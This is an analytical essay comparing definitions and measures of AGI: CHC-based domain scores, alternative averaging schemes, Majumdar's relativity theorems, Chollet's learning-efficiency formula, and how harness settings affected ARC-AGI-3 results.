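The narrow column is for systems that handle a clearly defined task or set of tasks, and the general column is for systems that handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The percentiles refer to adults who already have the skill in question, so a machine's written English is compared only with that of people fluent in English. A "competent" general system has to reach the 50th percentile on most cognitive tasks, but Morris and colleagues left the list of tasks for others to draw up.

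On this grid, whether AGI has arrived depends on which row counts as AGI. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a September 2026 article in *Scientific American*, Musser reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google similarly treats the level of intelligence and its generality as independent. On this view, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models were general though barely articulate. He and Peter Norvig announced on these grounds in 2023 that AGI had arrived. Many people now reserve the term for something close to superhuman, so they can agree with him about what the models do and still reject the announcement.

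The two columns are much cruder than the five rows. AlphaGo and a driverless taxi would both count as narrow, although one plays a single board game and the other has to cope with weather, roadworks and other drivers. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) replace the binary with the five degrees mentioned in the first section. They treat generality as one of four properties of an agent, along with autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity, and profile AlphaGo, a Waymo car, ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 with tools. They want to help regulators, who may hold back harmless agents and miss dangerous ones if they apply one standard to very different agents. Five degrees describe the taxi better than two, but someone still has to decide when two tasks are different enough to count as two kinds.

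### Ten abilities from human tests

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks, Dawn Song and colleagues, chooses tasks using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model from psychology. The model sorts human mental abilities into dozens of narrow ones, such as remembering arbitrary pairs, and groups these into broad ones, such as long-term memory. Psychologists, including Kevin McGrew, a co-author of the paper, built the model over decades by analysing which test scores tend to rise and fall together. Most major intelligence tests now follow it.

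McGrew had listed 16 broad abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six that are mostly physical or sensory, such as smell, touch and motor skill, and made ten domains out of the rest. Each domain is worth 10 points out of 100, and a score of 100 means AGI. The table gives scores for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

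| Domain | Sample test | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed dates and flight routes | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
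| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Count the people in a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

If passing a domain requires half its points, GPT-4 passes two domains and GPT-5 passes five. GPT-5 gets full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories, a profile unlike that of any healthy adult. Both models scored zero on the four retrieval points for avoiding made-up answers. A sample question for this skill asks for Napoleon's key strategy in his South African campaign, although he never fought there.

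These scores cover only GPT-4 and GPT-5, which were still the only models listed in a copy of the framework's website from August 2026. The framework has no fixed set of questions. Hendrycks and colleagues specify the abilities and give examples, and anyone can then test a model by hand with the best materials available. This prevents developers from training a model on the exact test, but two evaluators can use different questions and get different totals.

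Hendrycks and colleagues chose to weight the ten domains equally to favour breadth. The weights do not come from CHC. McGrew's list has a single ability for long-term storage and retrieval, which the framework splits into two domains. If these were merged, GPT-5's average over the resulting nine domains would be 61 instead of 57. The weights within a domain vary more. For example, speech recognition is worth four points and rhythm one. Working out an unstated rule from feedback, as people do in a well-known card-sorting test, is worth only one of the 100 points, and GPT-5 did not earn it.

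*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the framework with taking its domains from a theory that no AI company can revise to suit its product. But it lists several decisions the theory leaves open, including the weights, how to adapt human tests for machines, the conditions for testing memory and how to combine scores. It also criticises the definition for leaving unclear whether a system qualifies if it performs well only when prompted.

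Another measure shows how much freedom this leaves. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also draws on CHC, but uses only five domains and gives sensing and movement half of the total weight:

$$G = 0.5 \times \text{average of four reasoning domains} + 0.5 \times \text{sensorimotor score}$$

A machine that reasoned perfectly but had no body would score 50, as would a cat with full marks for movement and none for quantitative, fluid, visual or verbal reasoning. Both measures use the same psychological theory, but a body is worth half the total in one and nothing in the other, so the theory alone cannot determine how much a body counts.

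### What an average can hide

Agents P and Q, with scores of 100, 100, 10, 10 and four scores of 55, have the same arithmetic mean. The geometric mean, which multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root, separates them:

$$\sqrt[4]{100 \times 100 \times 10 \times 10} \approx 32 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sqrt[4]{55^4} = 55.$$

The better average depends on how the tasks arrive. Suppose each score is the percentage chance that the agent succeeds. If the tasks arrive one at a time and each is equally common, P and Q both succeed 55% of the time. If a job requires all four tasks in a row, P completes it 1% of the time and Q about 9%. The geometric mean of an agent's scores is the single per-task success rate that would give the same chance of completing the job. The arithmetic mean can therefore be a valid choice, but it assumes that success at one task can make up for failure at another.

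Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to that assumption. He argues that human abilities depend on one another, as reasoning depends on working memory, and that the weakest part often limits what a complex system can do. His measure uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent $p$:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $s_1, \dots, s_n$ are the scores. Setting $p = 1$ gives the arithmetic mean, and the formula approaches the geometric mean as $p$ approaches 0. Lower values penalise weak scores more, until only the lowest score matters. Fourati averages $M_p$ over all values of $p$ from −1 to 1. The results for the two models use an earlier version of GPT-5's score, 58 instead of 57.

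| Exponent | P | Q | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (arithmetic mean) | 55 | 55 | 27 | 58 |
| 0.5 | 43 | 55 | 16 | 50 |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 32 | 55 | 0 | 16 |
| −0.5 | 23 | 55 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 18 | 55 | 0 | 0 |
| Average from −1 to 1 | 33.5 | 55 | 7 | 24 |

The new measure cuts GPT-5's score by more than half. But GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, so its geometric mean should also be zero. Fourati gets a geometric mean of 16 by replacing the zero with one-millionth of full marks, to keep the formula from breaking down. Using one-thousandth instead would give about 31. The combined score of 24 depends much less on this choice.

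That combined score is still very sensitive to a single domain. A model with full marks in nine domains and none in the tenth would score about 38, compared with an arithmetic mean of 90. Fourati simulates a future model identical to GPT-5 except for a score of 30% in memory storage. The arithmetic mean would rise by three points, while his measure would rise from 24 to about 55. He sees this sensitivity as a strength because it rewards developers for fixing the worst weakness. It also makes the result depend on whether the test allows a model to save notes between sessions, which could earn those points without any change to the model itself.

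A person blind from birth is also a counterexample. They would score zero on tests that use pictures and videos, so their geometric mean would be zero. Their arithmetic mean would fall to at most 86, because the framework gives ten points to visual processing and four to visual working memory. Concluding from either score that such a person has no general intelligence, or almost none, would be absurd. Weakness in one domain matters when the agent has no other way to do the things that domain's abilities are used for, and no formula can determine from the scores alone whether it has another way.

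A strict average also depends on how finely someone divides the abilities. When Fourati applied geometric means within the domains, GPT-5's auditory score fell from 60% to nearly zero because the model failed at rhythm and musical judgment. Its reasoning score fell from 70% to 19%, or to 5% if every sub-ability counted equally. Any agent will fail at something if the categories are narrow enough, so finer divisions can push even a very capable agent's geometric mean towards zero.

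Fourati supports his measure by comparing it with other tests. His score of 24 for GPT-5 is closer than 58 to the model's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of unfamiliar puzzles, where two versions scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak evidence, because harder puzzles would have lowered the ARC-AGI-2 score without making GPT-5 less general, so there is no reason to expect that score to match his.

The choice of average does not affect which systems qualify as AGI under *A Definition of AGI*. A perfect total requires full marks in every domain, and a system with full marks in every domain scores 100 on every average in the family. The choice affects only how far from AGI other systems appear to be.

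### What the relativity theorems prove

Majumdar argues that this dependence on weights is unavoidable and that an agent is general only relative to a distribution of tasks. He defines AGI by nine conditions. An agent must be competent at a broad range of tasks, adapt within a task, carry experience over to new tasks, combine skills and cope with small disturbances. It must also pursue goals without reprogramming, benefit from tools, accurately estimate its chance of success and stay within constraints.

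Breadth, for example, means that when someone draws a task $\tau$ from the distribution $\mu$, agent $A$ with budget $B$ reaches a pass mark $\theta$ often enough:

$$\mathbb{P}_{\tau \sim \mu}\big(\Pi(\tau, A; B) \ge \theta\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

Here $\Pi$ is the agent's performance and $\delta$ is the failure rate the evaluator will tolerate. With $\delta = 0.05$, the agent must pass at least 95% of the time.

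His first theorem is that the same agent can qualify as general under one task distribution and fail under another. The proof puts all the weight on one task the agent does well, then all of it on one it does badly. But nobody would test for generality with a single task, and the theorem doesn't rule out an agent that qualifies under every distribution a reasonable evaluator might choose.

In the second theorem, Majumdar says that arbitrarily small changes to the distribution can make an agent lose its AGI status. The proof moves a fraction $\eta$ of the weight from the existing tasks to a task the agent fails. An agent that passes every other task then has a failure rate of $\eta$, so with a tolerance of 5% it keeps its status after a shift of 4% and loses it after a shift of 6%. For this agent, the change has to be larger than the tolerance, which is not arbitrarily small. An agent already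 failing 4.9% of the time would lose its status after a shift of about 0.1%.

The most useful result is about the worst possible weights. For a finite list of tasks, the lowest average that any weighting can produce is the agent's score on its weakest task:

$$\min_{\mu} \mathcal{G}_{\mu}(A;B) = \min_j \Pi(\tau_j, A; B)$$

An evaluator can lower P's average to 10 by counting only bookkeeping and cooking, and GPT-5's to zero by counting only memory storage, but Q averages 55 under any weighting. Majumdar concludes that no threshold for average performance can define AGI independently of the distribution. But his own equation implies that an agent passes under every weighting if its lowest score is above the threshold. An evaluator who sets a minimum score for every task therefore doesn't need weights, but still needs a list of tasks.

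Another theorem limits the expected gap between an agent's average score on the tasks it has practised and its average on new ones. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and the agent has kept an amount of information $I$ about its $n$ practice tasks, the expected gap is at most $\sqrt{2I/n}$. For $I = 50$ and $n = 10{,}000$ the limit is 0.1. The theorem assumes that the practice tasks and the new tasks come from the same distribution, although Majumdar presents it as a limit on generalisation across families of tasks. It therefore can't be used to predict how well an agent that has practised chess will learn to cook.

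The theorem on robustness has a similar gap. By this theorem, an agent cannot be robust if some disturbance lowers its performance on any share of tasks, however small. The proof works only if the evaluator tolerates no failures. If the evaluator tolerates failure on 5% of tasks, a disturbance that harms performance on 1% of them is acceptable.

Majumdar's final argument uses Rice's theorem, by which no program can determine, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. He infers that no procedure can reliably certify AGI and that a machine cannot certify itself. But Rice's theorem covers programs that may run forever, while his agents have a budget. If the list of tasks is finite and each has a time limit, an evaluator can run the agent on all of them. Certifying success over an infinite family of tasks is much harder, but people do not normally require such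 proof to call someone versatile.

These gaps weaken the theorems more than they weaken Majumdar's advice to state the scope, weights, scoring rule and budget. He calls forecasts of when AGI will arrive a category error, but his argument applies only to forecasts that leave out these details.

### The charge of circularity

Human-based definitions specify which tasks count, but Goldfeder and colleagues argue that their supporters reason in a circle, defining generality in human terms and then holding up humans as the model of generality. By the same logic, we could define intelligence as catching moths in the dark and conclude that bats are the most general animals.

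The charge holds for the claim that humans are general. If "general" means "able to do what humans can do", that claim is true by definition, and we learn nothing about humans from it. Anyone who wants to answer LeCun needs independent evidence of human breadth, such as the variety of things people have learned that evolution could not have prepared them for.

But the claim that a machine matches human breadth is not circular, because the machine can fail the test, as GPT-5 did in several domains. Similarly, defining zero Celsius as the freezing point of water makes "water freezes at zero" true by definition, but a thermometer in a garden still gives new information. Goldfeder and colleagues' stronger objection is that a human standard is too narrow, because it gives no credit for useful things that people can't do. But their own alternative, superhuman adaptable intelligence, keeps human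 tasks at its core and only adds to them.

They anticipate the objection that this is only a dispute about words, and answer that the name of a field's final goal influences what people build, and that calling humans general has encouraged researchers to imitate them. That is a sensible worry about the name, but it does not show that tests of human abilities are useless.

OpenAI's definition, which Goldfeder and colleagues also criticize, avoids this circularity. Its charter describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work," so the market determines which tasks count, and human performance only sets the standard. Goldfeder and colleagues list OpenAI's wording twice in their table of failed definitions, once misattributing it to Morris and colleagues. They call it inconsistent in one row and impossible to assess in the other.

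The second verdict is more persuasive than the first. The charter does not claim that paid work covers every task, so it can leave some out without contradicting itself. But the set of valuable jobs keeps changing, partly because of AI. If machines make translation almost free, it may stop counting as "economically valuable work" just as machines master it. An evaluator could use the list of jobs as it stood on a certain date, but the charter does not specify a date.

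### Learning from one example

Hendrycks and colleagues defend their human standard by calling people the only existing example of general intelligence. This is a reason to study people, but one example cannot show which of its features matter. Someone who had seen only birds fly might think that flight requires feathers, although bats fly without them.

In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) acknowledges this problem and proposes a test of necessity. He includes a feature of human intelligence only if any general intelligence would need it and at least two fields support it. He looks for support in AI research, anthropology, law and economics, and reduces 30 candidates to 23. One of the 23 is a connection between symbols and the things they refer to. Anthropologists observe that people form concepts by handling objects, and Bakshi adds that an agent whose words had no connection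 to the shared world could not serve as a witness.

The test addresses the right question, but the evidence is not enough to settle it. Anthropology, law and economics all study human beings, so even when they agree, they are drawing on a single example. Their agreement can show that people rely on a feature, but showing that every possible mind needs it would require either a proof or a second kind of mind to study.

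Language models may be a partial second example, and they suggest that human categories fit other systems poorly. In people, language is a separate faculty, and someone who loses it through brain damage may still play chess or compose music. Agüera y Arcas tells Musser that language models have no clean separation between language and reasoning. If he is right, separate scores for "reading and writing" and "reasoning" may measure two abilities in a person but largely one in a model. Conversely, GPT-5 has excellent recall of what it learned in training but cannot store anything new, so a model can have one kind of memory without another that normally accompanies it in people.

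This makes the result less informative about anything outside the test, although the ten domains are still useful to an employer who cares whether a system can remember yesterday's instructions, whatever the reason. Psychologists have found that people who can reverse a list of numbers also tend to be better at mental arithmetic, probably because both use working memory. Researchers would have to establish separately that the same connection holds in a machine.

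### Kitchens and cats

The sharpest disagreement about human tasks is over physical ones. In a 2026 *Nature* article titled *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and his colleagues Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks answered yes. Goldfeder and colleagues read the article as claiming that language alone is enough for intelligence. They reply with Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's Coffee Test, in which a machine has to make a cup of coffee in a kitchen it has never seen. They think this task shows how well people adapt to unfamiliar surroundings, which a language test would not measure.

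LeCun has long made a similar point, arguing that a house cat understands the physical world better than the most advanced AI systems and that no robot can match what it does. This fits Moravec's paradox, the observation that chess is easy for computers and walking is hard, while the opposite is true for people. Goldfeder and colleagues explain the paradox by evolution. In their account, walking feels easy because our ancestors needed it to survive, and chess feels hard because they didn't need it. If they are right, our sense of which tasks need intelligence is unreliable, and a test that leaves out movement may leave out some of the hardest things people do.

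Hendrycks and colleagues exclude motor skills because they want to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors and limbs. This is reasonable, since a person paralysed from the neck down would fail the Coffee Test without being any less intelligent. But they apply the principle inconsistently, because they give points for reaction time, moving a virtual mouse and having a natural-sounding voice.

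The kitchen task also tests more than physical ability. Someone who cannot move could still look around through a camera and tell a helper which cupboard to try, when to stop pouring and what to do if the filters have run out. A machine could take the same test with a human helper who follows its instructions literally. Success would show that it understood the kitchen and lacked only a body, while failure would support LeCun's view.

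*A Definition of AGI* includes a small test of this kind, a visual question about which path a zip should follow to close a suitcase. It belongs to a group of spatial reasoning questions on which GPT-5 scored zero. That supports LeCun's view of the models of 2025, but the group is worth only two points out of 100, so it hardly affects the total.

Agüera y Arcas defends language as the more important test. Predicting the next word in any text requires a great deal of knowledge about the world, so he suggests that a system that masters language gains much broader abilities. He also points out that models can call on other programs where they are weak. This explains why a language model can attempt so many tasks, but it doesn't establish that text contains everything a cat knows about a physical skill such as jumping onto a shelf.

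Other researchers told Musser that current models fall short for reasons unrelated to bodies. Ben Goertzel, who had been using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, found that it worked faster than he did but did nothing he couldn't do himself, and he felt it lacked a creative spark. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, thinks a truly intelligent system would read far less than a person and learn much more from it, without needing the entire internet. No list of tasks can settle Bach's objection, because two systems with the same score on every task may have needed very different amounts of experience to reach it.

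## Should an agent be judged by what it can do or by what it can learn?

Bach's concern with how much experience a system needs is also central to Chollet's theory of intelligence. Chollet argues that developers can make a program skilled at a task without requiring it to cope with anything unfamiliar. They can write their own knowledge of the task into the program, as with the chess machine in the first section, or they can give a learning program so many examples that it hardly ever meets a new case.

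To illustrate the second way, he describes a program that keeps a table of every situation it has met, each with a good response. In a new situation, the program finds the most similar stored one and copies its response. Even a learner this simple could master any video game with unlimited data, because the game can generate as many situations as the table needs. But the added data would improve the program only at that game.

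OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, came close to this in practice. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players, but could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably within days.

Skill is better evidence of intelligence in people than in machines, which can be given more built-in knowledge and training. Nobody is born knowing chess, and a lifetime allows only so much practice, so a strong human player must be an efficient learner who could probably have learned other things too. Chollet uses this to explain the "AI effect", the habit of no longer calling a task a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. He thinks critics are right not to call the machine intelligent, because the intelligence was in the engineers who worked out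 how to build it.

### A formula for learning efficiency

Chollet models a learner as a system that writes a program for each task. During training, the learner responds to a series of situations, called the *curriculum*, and uses the feedback on each response to revise its program. The finished program then runs on new situations without further help from the learner, and its average result is the learner's *skill* at the task.

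The formula is defined over a scope of tasks. Each task $T$ has a threshold $\theta_T$, the skill level that counts as solving it, and a value $\omega_T$, which reflects how much the evaluator cares about it. Both are subjective choices. The other terms use Kolmogorov complexity. Let $S$ be the shortest program that solves the task, $K(S)$ its length in bits, and $K(S \mid x)$ the length of the shortest program that outputs $S$ when given $x$ as input.

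*Priors* are the share of the solution that the learner has before training. If $A_0$ is the untrained learner, then

$$\mathrm{Prior} = \frac{K(S) - K(S \mid A_0)}{K(S)}.$$

Only relevant knowledge counts, so an encyclopaedia inside the learner adds almost nothing to its priors for a maze.

*Experience* is the relevant new information that the learner receives during training. When a learner in state $A_t$ receives data $d_t$ at step $t$, the amount is $K(S \mid A_t) - K(S \mid A_t, d_t)$. Chollet adds up these amounts and divides by $K(S)$. A lesson the learner has already absorbed adds nothing, but a lesson that a slow learner needs to hear three times counts each time, because it is still new to that learner.

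*Generalisation difficulty* measures how far the new situations differ from the training ones. Let $S_{\text{train}}$ be the shortest program that would have done perfectly in training. Then

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{K(S \mid S_{\text{train}}, A_0)}{K(S)}.$$

Chollet describes this as the share of the solution that the training program explains, but his formula gives the share it leaves unexplained, which is the right quantity for measuring difficulty. In his example, points on a line are labelled true or false. In training, −0.75 is false and 0.15 is true, so the very short rule "true if positive" fits both. The rule fails on the next point, −0.1, which is true. A longer program that stored both training points and copied the label of the nearest one would have been right.

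The intelligence of a learner over a scope is then

$$I = \underset{T \in \text{scope}}{\operatorname{Avg}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} p_C\, \frac{\mathrm{GD}_{T,C}}{\mathrm{Prior}_T + \mathrm{Exp}_{T,C}}\right].$$

The sum covers only the curricula $C$ after which the learner solves the task, and $p_C$ is the probability of curriculum $C$. A learner that succeeds half the time therefore gets about half the credit.

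Suppose that solving a task takes a 100-bit program. Two learners, Quick and Slow, both start with 20 of those bits and must learn the other 80 from training. Quick absorbs each lesson the first time, while Slow needs it three times. Knowing the best training program would still leave 50 bits of the solution unexplained. A third learner, Prepared, starts with 90 bits that its developers wrote in. All three end up with the same skill, and the task's value and threshold are both 1.

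| Learner | Priors | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Slow | 0.2 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 0.19 |
| Prepared | 0.9 | 0.1 | at most 0.1 | at most 0.10 |

All three would rank equally on an ordinary test, and Prepared would finish fastest. But Prepared ranks last under the formula because it had almost nothing left to work out.

The formula rewards breadth only when both learners are averaged over the same list of tasks. Chollet also speaks of a learner's own scope, meaning the valued tasks it is able to learn. If one learner can master only one task out of ten, with an efficiency of 0.5, and another can master all ten with an efficiency of 0.3, the narrow learner scores higher when each is averaged over its own scope. Over all ten tasks, the narrow learner scores 0.05 and the broad one 0.3.

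Nobody can calculate the formula exactly because it relies on Kolmogorov complexity. Venkatasubramanian, Kar and colleagues (2021) built a computable substitute in *Towards A Measure of General Machine Intelligence*, though its scope is much smaller. Their system takes a task in English, such as searching the web and saving the results, and writes a program by connecting ready-made blocks. A scoring function compares this program with a reference solution. The same kind of comparison gives the generalisation difficulty, which is high if no training example has a similar solution. A correct program could lose points for differing from the reference, so the researchers restrict the blocks until most tasks have one obvious solution.

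### Why the scope is human

Chollet recommends limiting the scope to human tasks because they are the only broad set that researchers currently understand, and because the value of any scope is subjective. He rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to put every agent on a single absolute scale.

He calls human intelligence general only in a limited sense, and route-finding is one of his better examples. People can quickly find a nearly shortest route through a small number of points. But when the goal is the longest route, they do worse than a program that always goes to the farthest remaining point. This result would support LeCun's argument better than his count of functions does, because the task has a clear structure and a tiny program outperforms people at it. However, it doesn't show that people can't learn the task, since anyone who is told the farthest-point rule can follow it with a pencil.

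A fair comparison between people and machines also has to control for priors. Chollet takes his list of priors from Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology that proposes innate assumptions about objects, agents with goals, small numbers, and basic geometry. A test should rely on these assumptions and avoid words, learned symbols, and familiar games such as chess. He doesn't control for innate learning strategies, because he considers them part of the intelligence he wants to measure. He admits that the line between a learning strategy and knowledge is partly subjective.

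### Three versions of one test

Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) to meet these conditions. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second, for example by filling in enclosed shapes. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rules differ from task to task, so memorised answers help little.

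People found the first version of the test easy. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the annual competition, two people who tried the hidden tasks scored 97% and 98%, and together they solved every task. The winner of a 2020 contest solved only about 20%, using a program that searched through huge numbers of possible rules. Rewarding this method was a weakness in the test, because brute-force search is another way to gain skill without being good at learning.

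ARC Prize, the foundation that maintains the tests, kept the format for the second version but designed tasks that resist brute force. The new tasks take people about five minutes each instead of 30 seconds. Between two and ten untrained people tried each task, and at least two of them solved it. The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24%.

The third version replaced the grids with games. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes hundreds of handmade, turn-based environments without instructions, rules or stated goals. A player has to experiment to find out what counts as winning, then plan how to win. The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people, so it includes a rough measure of experience. The table gives the best scores in ARC Prize's *Results* as of November 2026.

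| Version | What the test-taker does | Main change | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Infers a rule from example grids | | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | Infers a rule from example grids | Resists brute-force search | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Plays an unfamiliar game | Player must explore and discover the goal | 100% |

### One model, two scores

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two scores for a single model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

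The difference comes from the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the games and determines what the model can remember between moves. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and replaces a long conversation with a summary. ARC Prize ran Astra on both harnesses at six settings for how much the model reasons before acting.

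| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The amount of reasoning makes hardly any difference with the Provider Adapter but a large one with the Standard harness, perhaps because there the model has to work out again what it has forgotten. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning effort and a good memory beat Astra with maximum effort and a poor memory by 34 points.

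OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) found the same problem about five weeks earlier with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. At the time, the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once a conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising long conversations raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output to about a sixth.

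A person who forgot their plan after every move would probably play badly too, but few people would call them a slow learner. In these games, anything a model learns has to stay in its working record, so a harness that deletes part of the record also deletes some of what the model learned. The Standard score therefore measures learning together with skill at taking notes. That skill matters, and ARC Prize expects a future AGI to succeed under Standard conditions. But the Provider Adapter score seems closer to measuring how quickly the model can learn a game.

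TNW's headline overstates the harness's contribution. The harness contains no knowledge of the games, and Sol scored only 38.3% on the public set with similar settings. Astra also scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, where Sol had scored 7.8%. But TNW is right that the widely repeated comparison of 99.9% with 7.8% mixes two different tests. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* attributes Astra's record to "heavy prompt optimization", but ARC Prize's explanation is about memory, not prompts.

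Other models have since reached similar scores. In November, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The list does not specify the harness, but it has the original GPT-6 at 99.95%, so these are probably not Standard scores.

### Fast learning or good preparation

Astra's scores come from games that ARC Prize keeps semi-private, so it could not simply have memorised published solutions. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than models even after models learned to finish the games.

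Astra's notes also look like a learner's. It invented a compact notation for each game to record where objects were and which moves to make next. In a separate setup that let it run code, it wrote a route-finder for a maze game, added rules for combat and moving guards, and checked its predictions against what happened. Human participants had no code or scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats the results from that setup as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

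ARC Prize set the human baseline by testing about 500 members of the public and taking the median number of actions among those who completed each level, so people who gave up do not affect it. The claim that "Humans can solve 100% of the environments" means that some people solved each one. OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored only 48% on the public games, so a model near 100% would be well ahead of a typical person.

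But counting actions covers only part of Chollet's denominator, because it measures experience inside a game and ignores the knowledge the model started with. In 2019, Chollet wrote that researchers should not use such a test on systems with more extensive priors than the test assumes. Every large language model has far more than Core Knowledge. This may matter little if most of what a model has read is irrelevant to an unfamiliar game, since his formula hardly counts irrelevant knowledge. But training on thousands of similar puzzle games would be relevant, and anyone could produce such games once the public examples were available. Nobody can tell from the scores whether a developer trained a model this way.

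An experiment by Agno, a company that makes agent software, shows how much preparation can improve an agent's score. Bedi (2026), in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, gave a smaller model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, manuals that GPT-5.6 had written about the same games. Gemini scored 96.42, just above the human baseline of 95.4 for those games. GPT-5.6 had already done much of the learning, so judging Gemini only by its moves would overstate how much it had learned itself. In Chollet's terms, the manuals turned GPT-5.6's experience into priors for Gemini.

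The manuals did not work equally well for every model, so using a manual evidently takes some ability too. In another run with manuals, Gemini scored 88.78, while Agno reports 50.10 for DeepSeek V4 Flash, which had completed 106 of the 183 levels when it stopped. In the same experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.15 in a "cold" run, apparently without manuals. This model has therefore scored 13.3, 38.3 and 96.15 on the same public games under three different setups.

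High scores on the earlier versions are also poor evidence of fast learning in general. ARC Prize lists Inkling 2 Small at 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. The harness may explain some of the drop. But if the grid puzzles in the first two versions measured a general ability to learn new things, we would expect the model to score higher on ARC-AGI-3, which uses simple games that untrained people can play.

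So the best models seem to learn new games of this kind very quickly, but we don't know how much specific preparation that took. A surprise test in an entirely new format would be better evidence than another score near 100%. ARC Prize says that its games have fixed rules and closed goals, unlike the real world, and it does not claim that Astra is AGI.

### Learning within a prompt

DeepMind's Adaptive Agent Team had tested adaptation across many tasks three years earlier, in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). Their agent, AdA, trained in a simulated three-dimensional world that could generate an enormous variety of tasks. In some, AdA had to bring objects together to produce a new one, under rules it could discover only by experimenting. It had several attempts at each task and could remember the earlier ones. On tasks the team wrote by hand and kept out of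 training, AdA improved between attempts about as quickly as human players did.

AdA's network did not change during these attempts. Everything it learned about a new task went into its memory, and it adapted quickly largely because very long training on other tasks had taught it to use that memory. The team found that larger networks and a richer supply of training tasks both improved adaptation.

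The 2026 experiments found a similar kind of learning in language models that were not restricted to one simulated world. A model's weights stay fixed while it plays an ARC-AGI-3 game, yet it uses what it discovered in earlier levels to play later ones. Its play is therefore hard to classify as doing or learning. If we count only the fixed model as the agent, it is doing something it can already do, which is play unfamiliar games, but if we also count its working record, the agent is learning during the test.

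Chollet's framework can describe both what an agent can do and what it can learn. Its evaluation phase uses a frozen program, but he allows that program a working memory, and he says that evaluation in real life involves the whole adapting system. An evaluator could therefore count a model's first hundred moves either as training or as part of the test, and this choice changes the score even when the model's behavior is the same.

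The more useful distinction may be how long the learning lasts. A person who learns a game still knows it days later, but a language model forgets it when a new conversation starts unless some software saved its notes. *A Definition of AGI* gave GPT-5 no points for storing new memories for this reason. If agent R, from the first section, forgot each skill as it learned the next, it would reach 80 on each task in turn but never on all of them at once.

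### Specialists that adapt

Goldfeder and colleagues agree with Chollet that learning matters more than existing skill, but they reject his use of humans as the standard. Their superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI) would learn to outdo humans at any human task, and would learn other useful tasks too. They measure it by how fast an agent learns new skills. They argue that testing skills one by one is hopeless because no list of skills could be complete, and that speed gives researchers something definite to improve.

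However, measuring learning speed also requires a list of tasks. An agent might learn a language in an hour and take a year to learn to dance, so its average speed depends on which tasks the evaluator includes and how much each counts. The word "useful" in Goldfeder and colleagues' definition is supposed to settle this, but they leave it undefined and say that its exact meaning makes little difference to their argument. Its meaning greatly affects the measurement, though, because judging by economic value would favour an agent that learns accounting quickly, while judging by what a society thinks important might favour one that learns to look after children. They criticise OpenAI's definition because evaluators would need an ever-growing set of tasks, but their own definition has the same problem.

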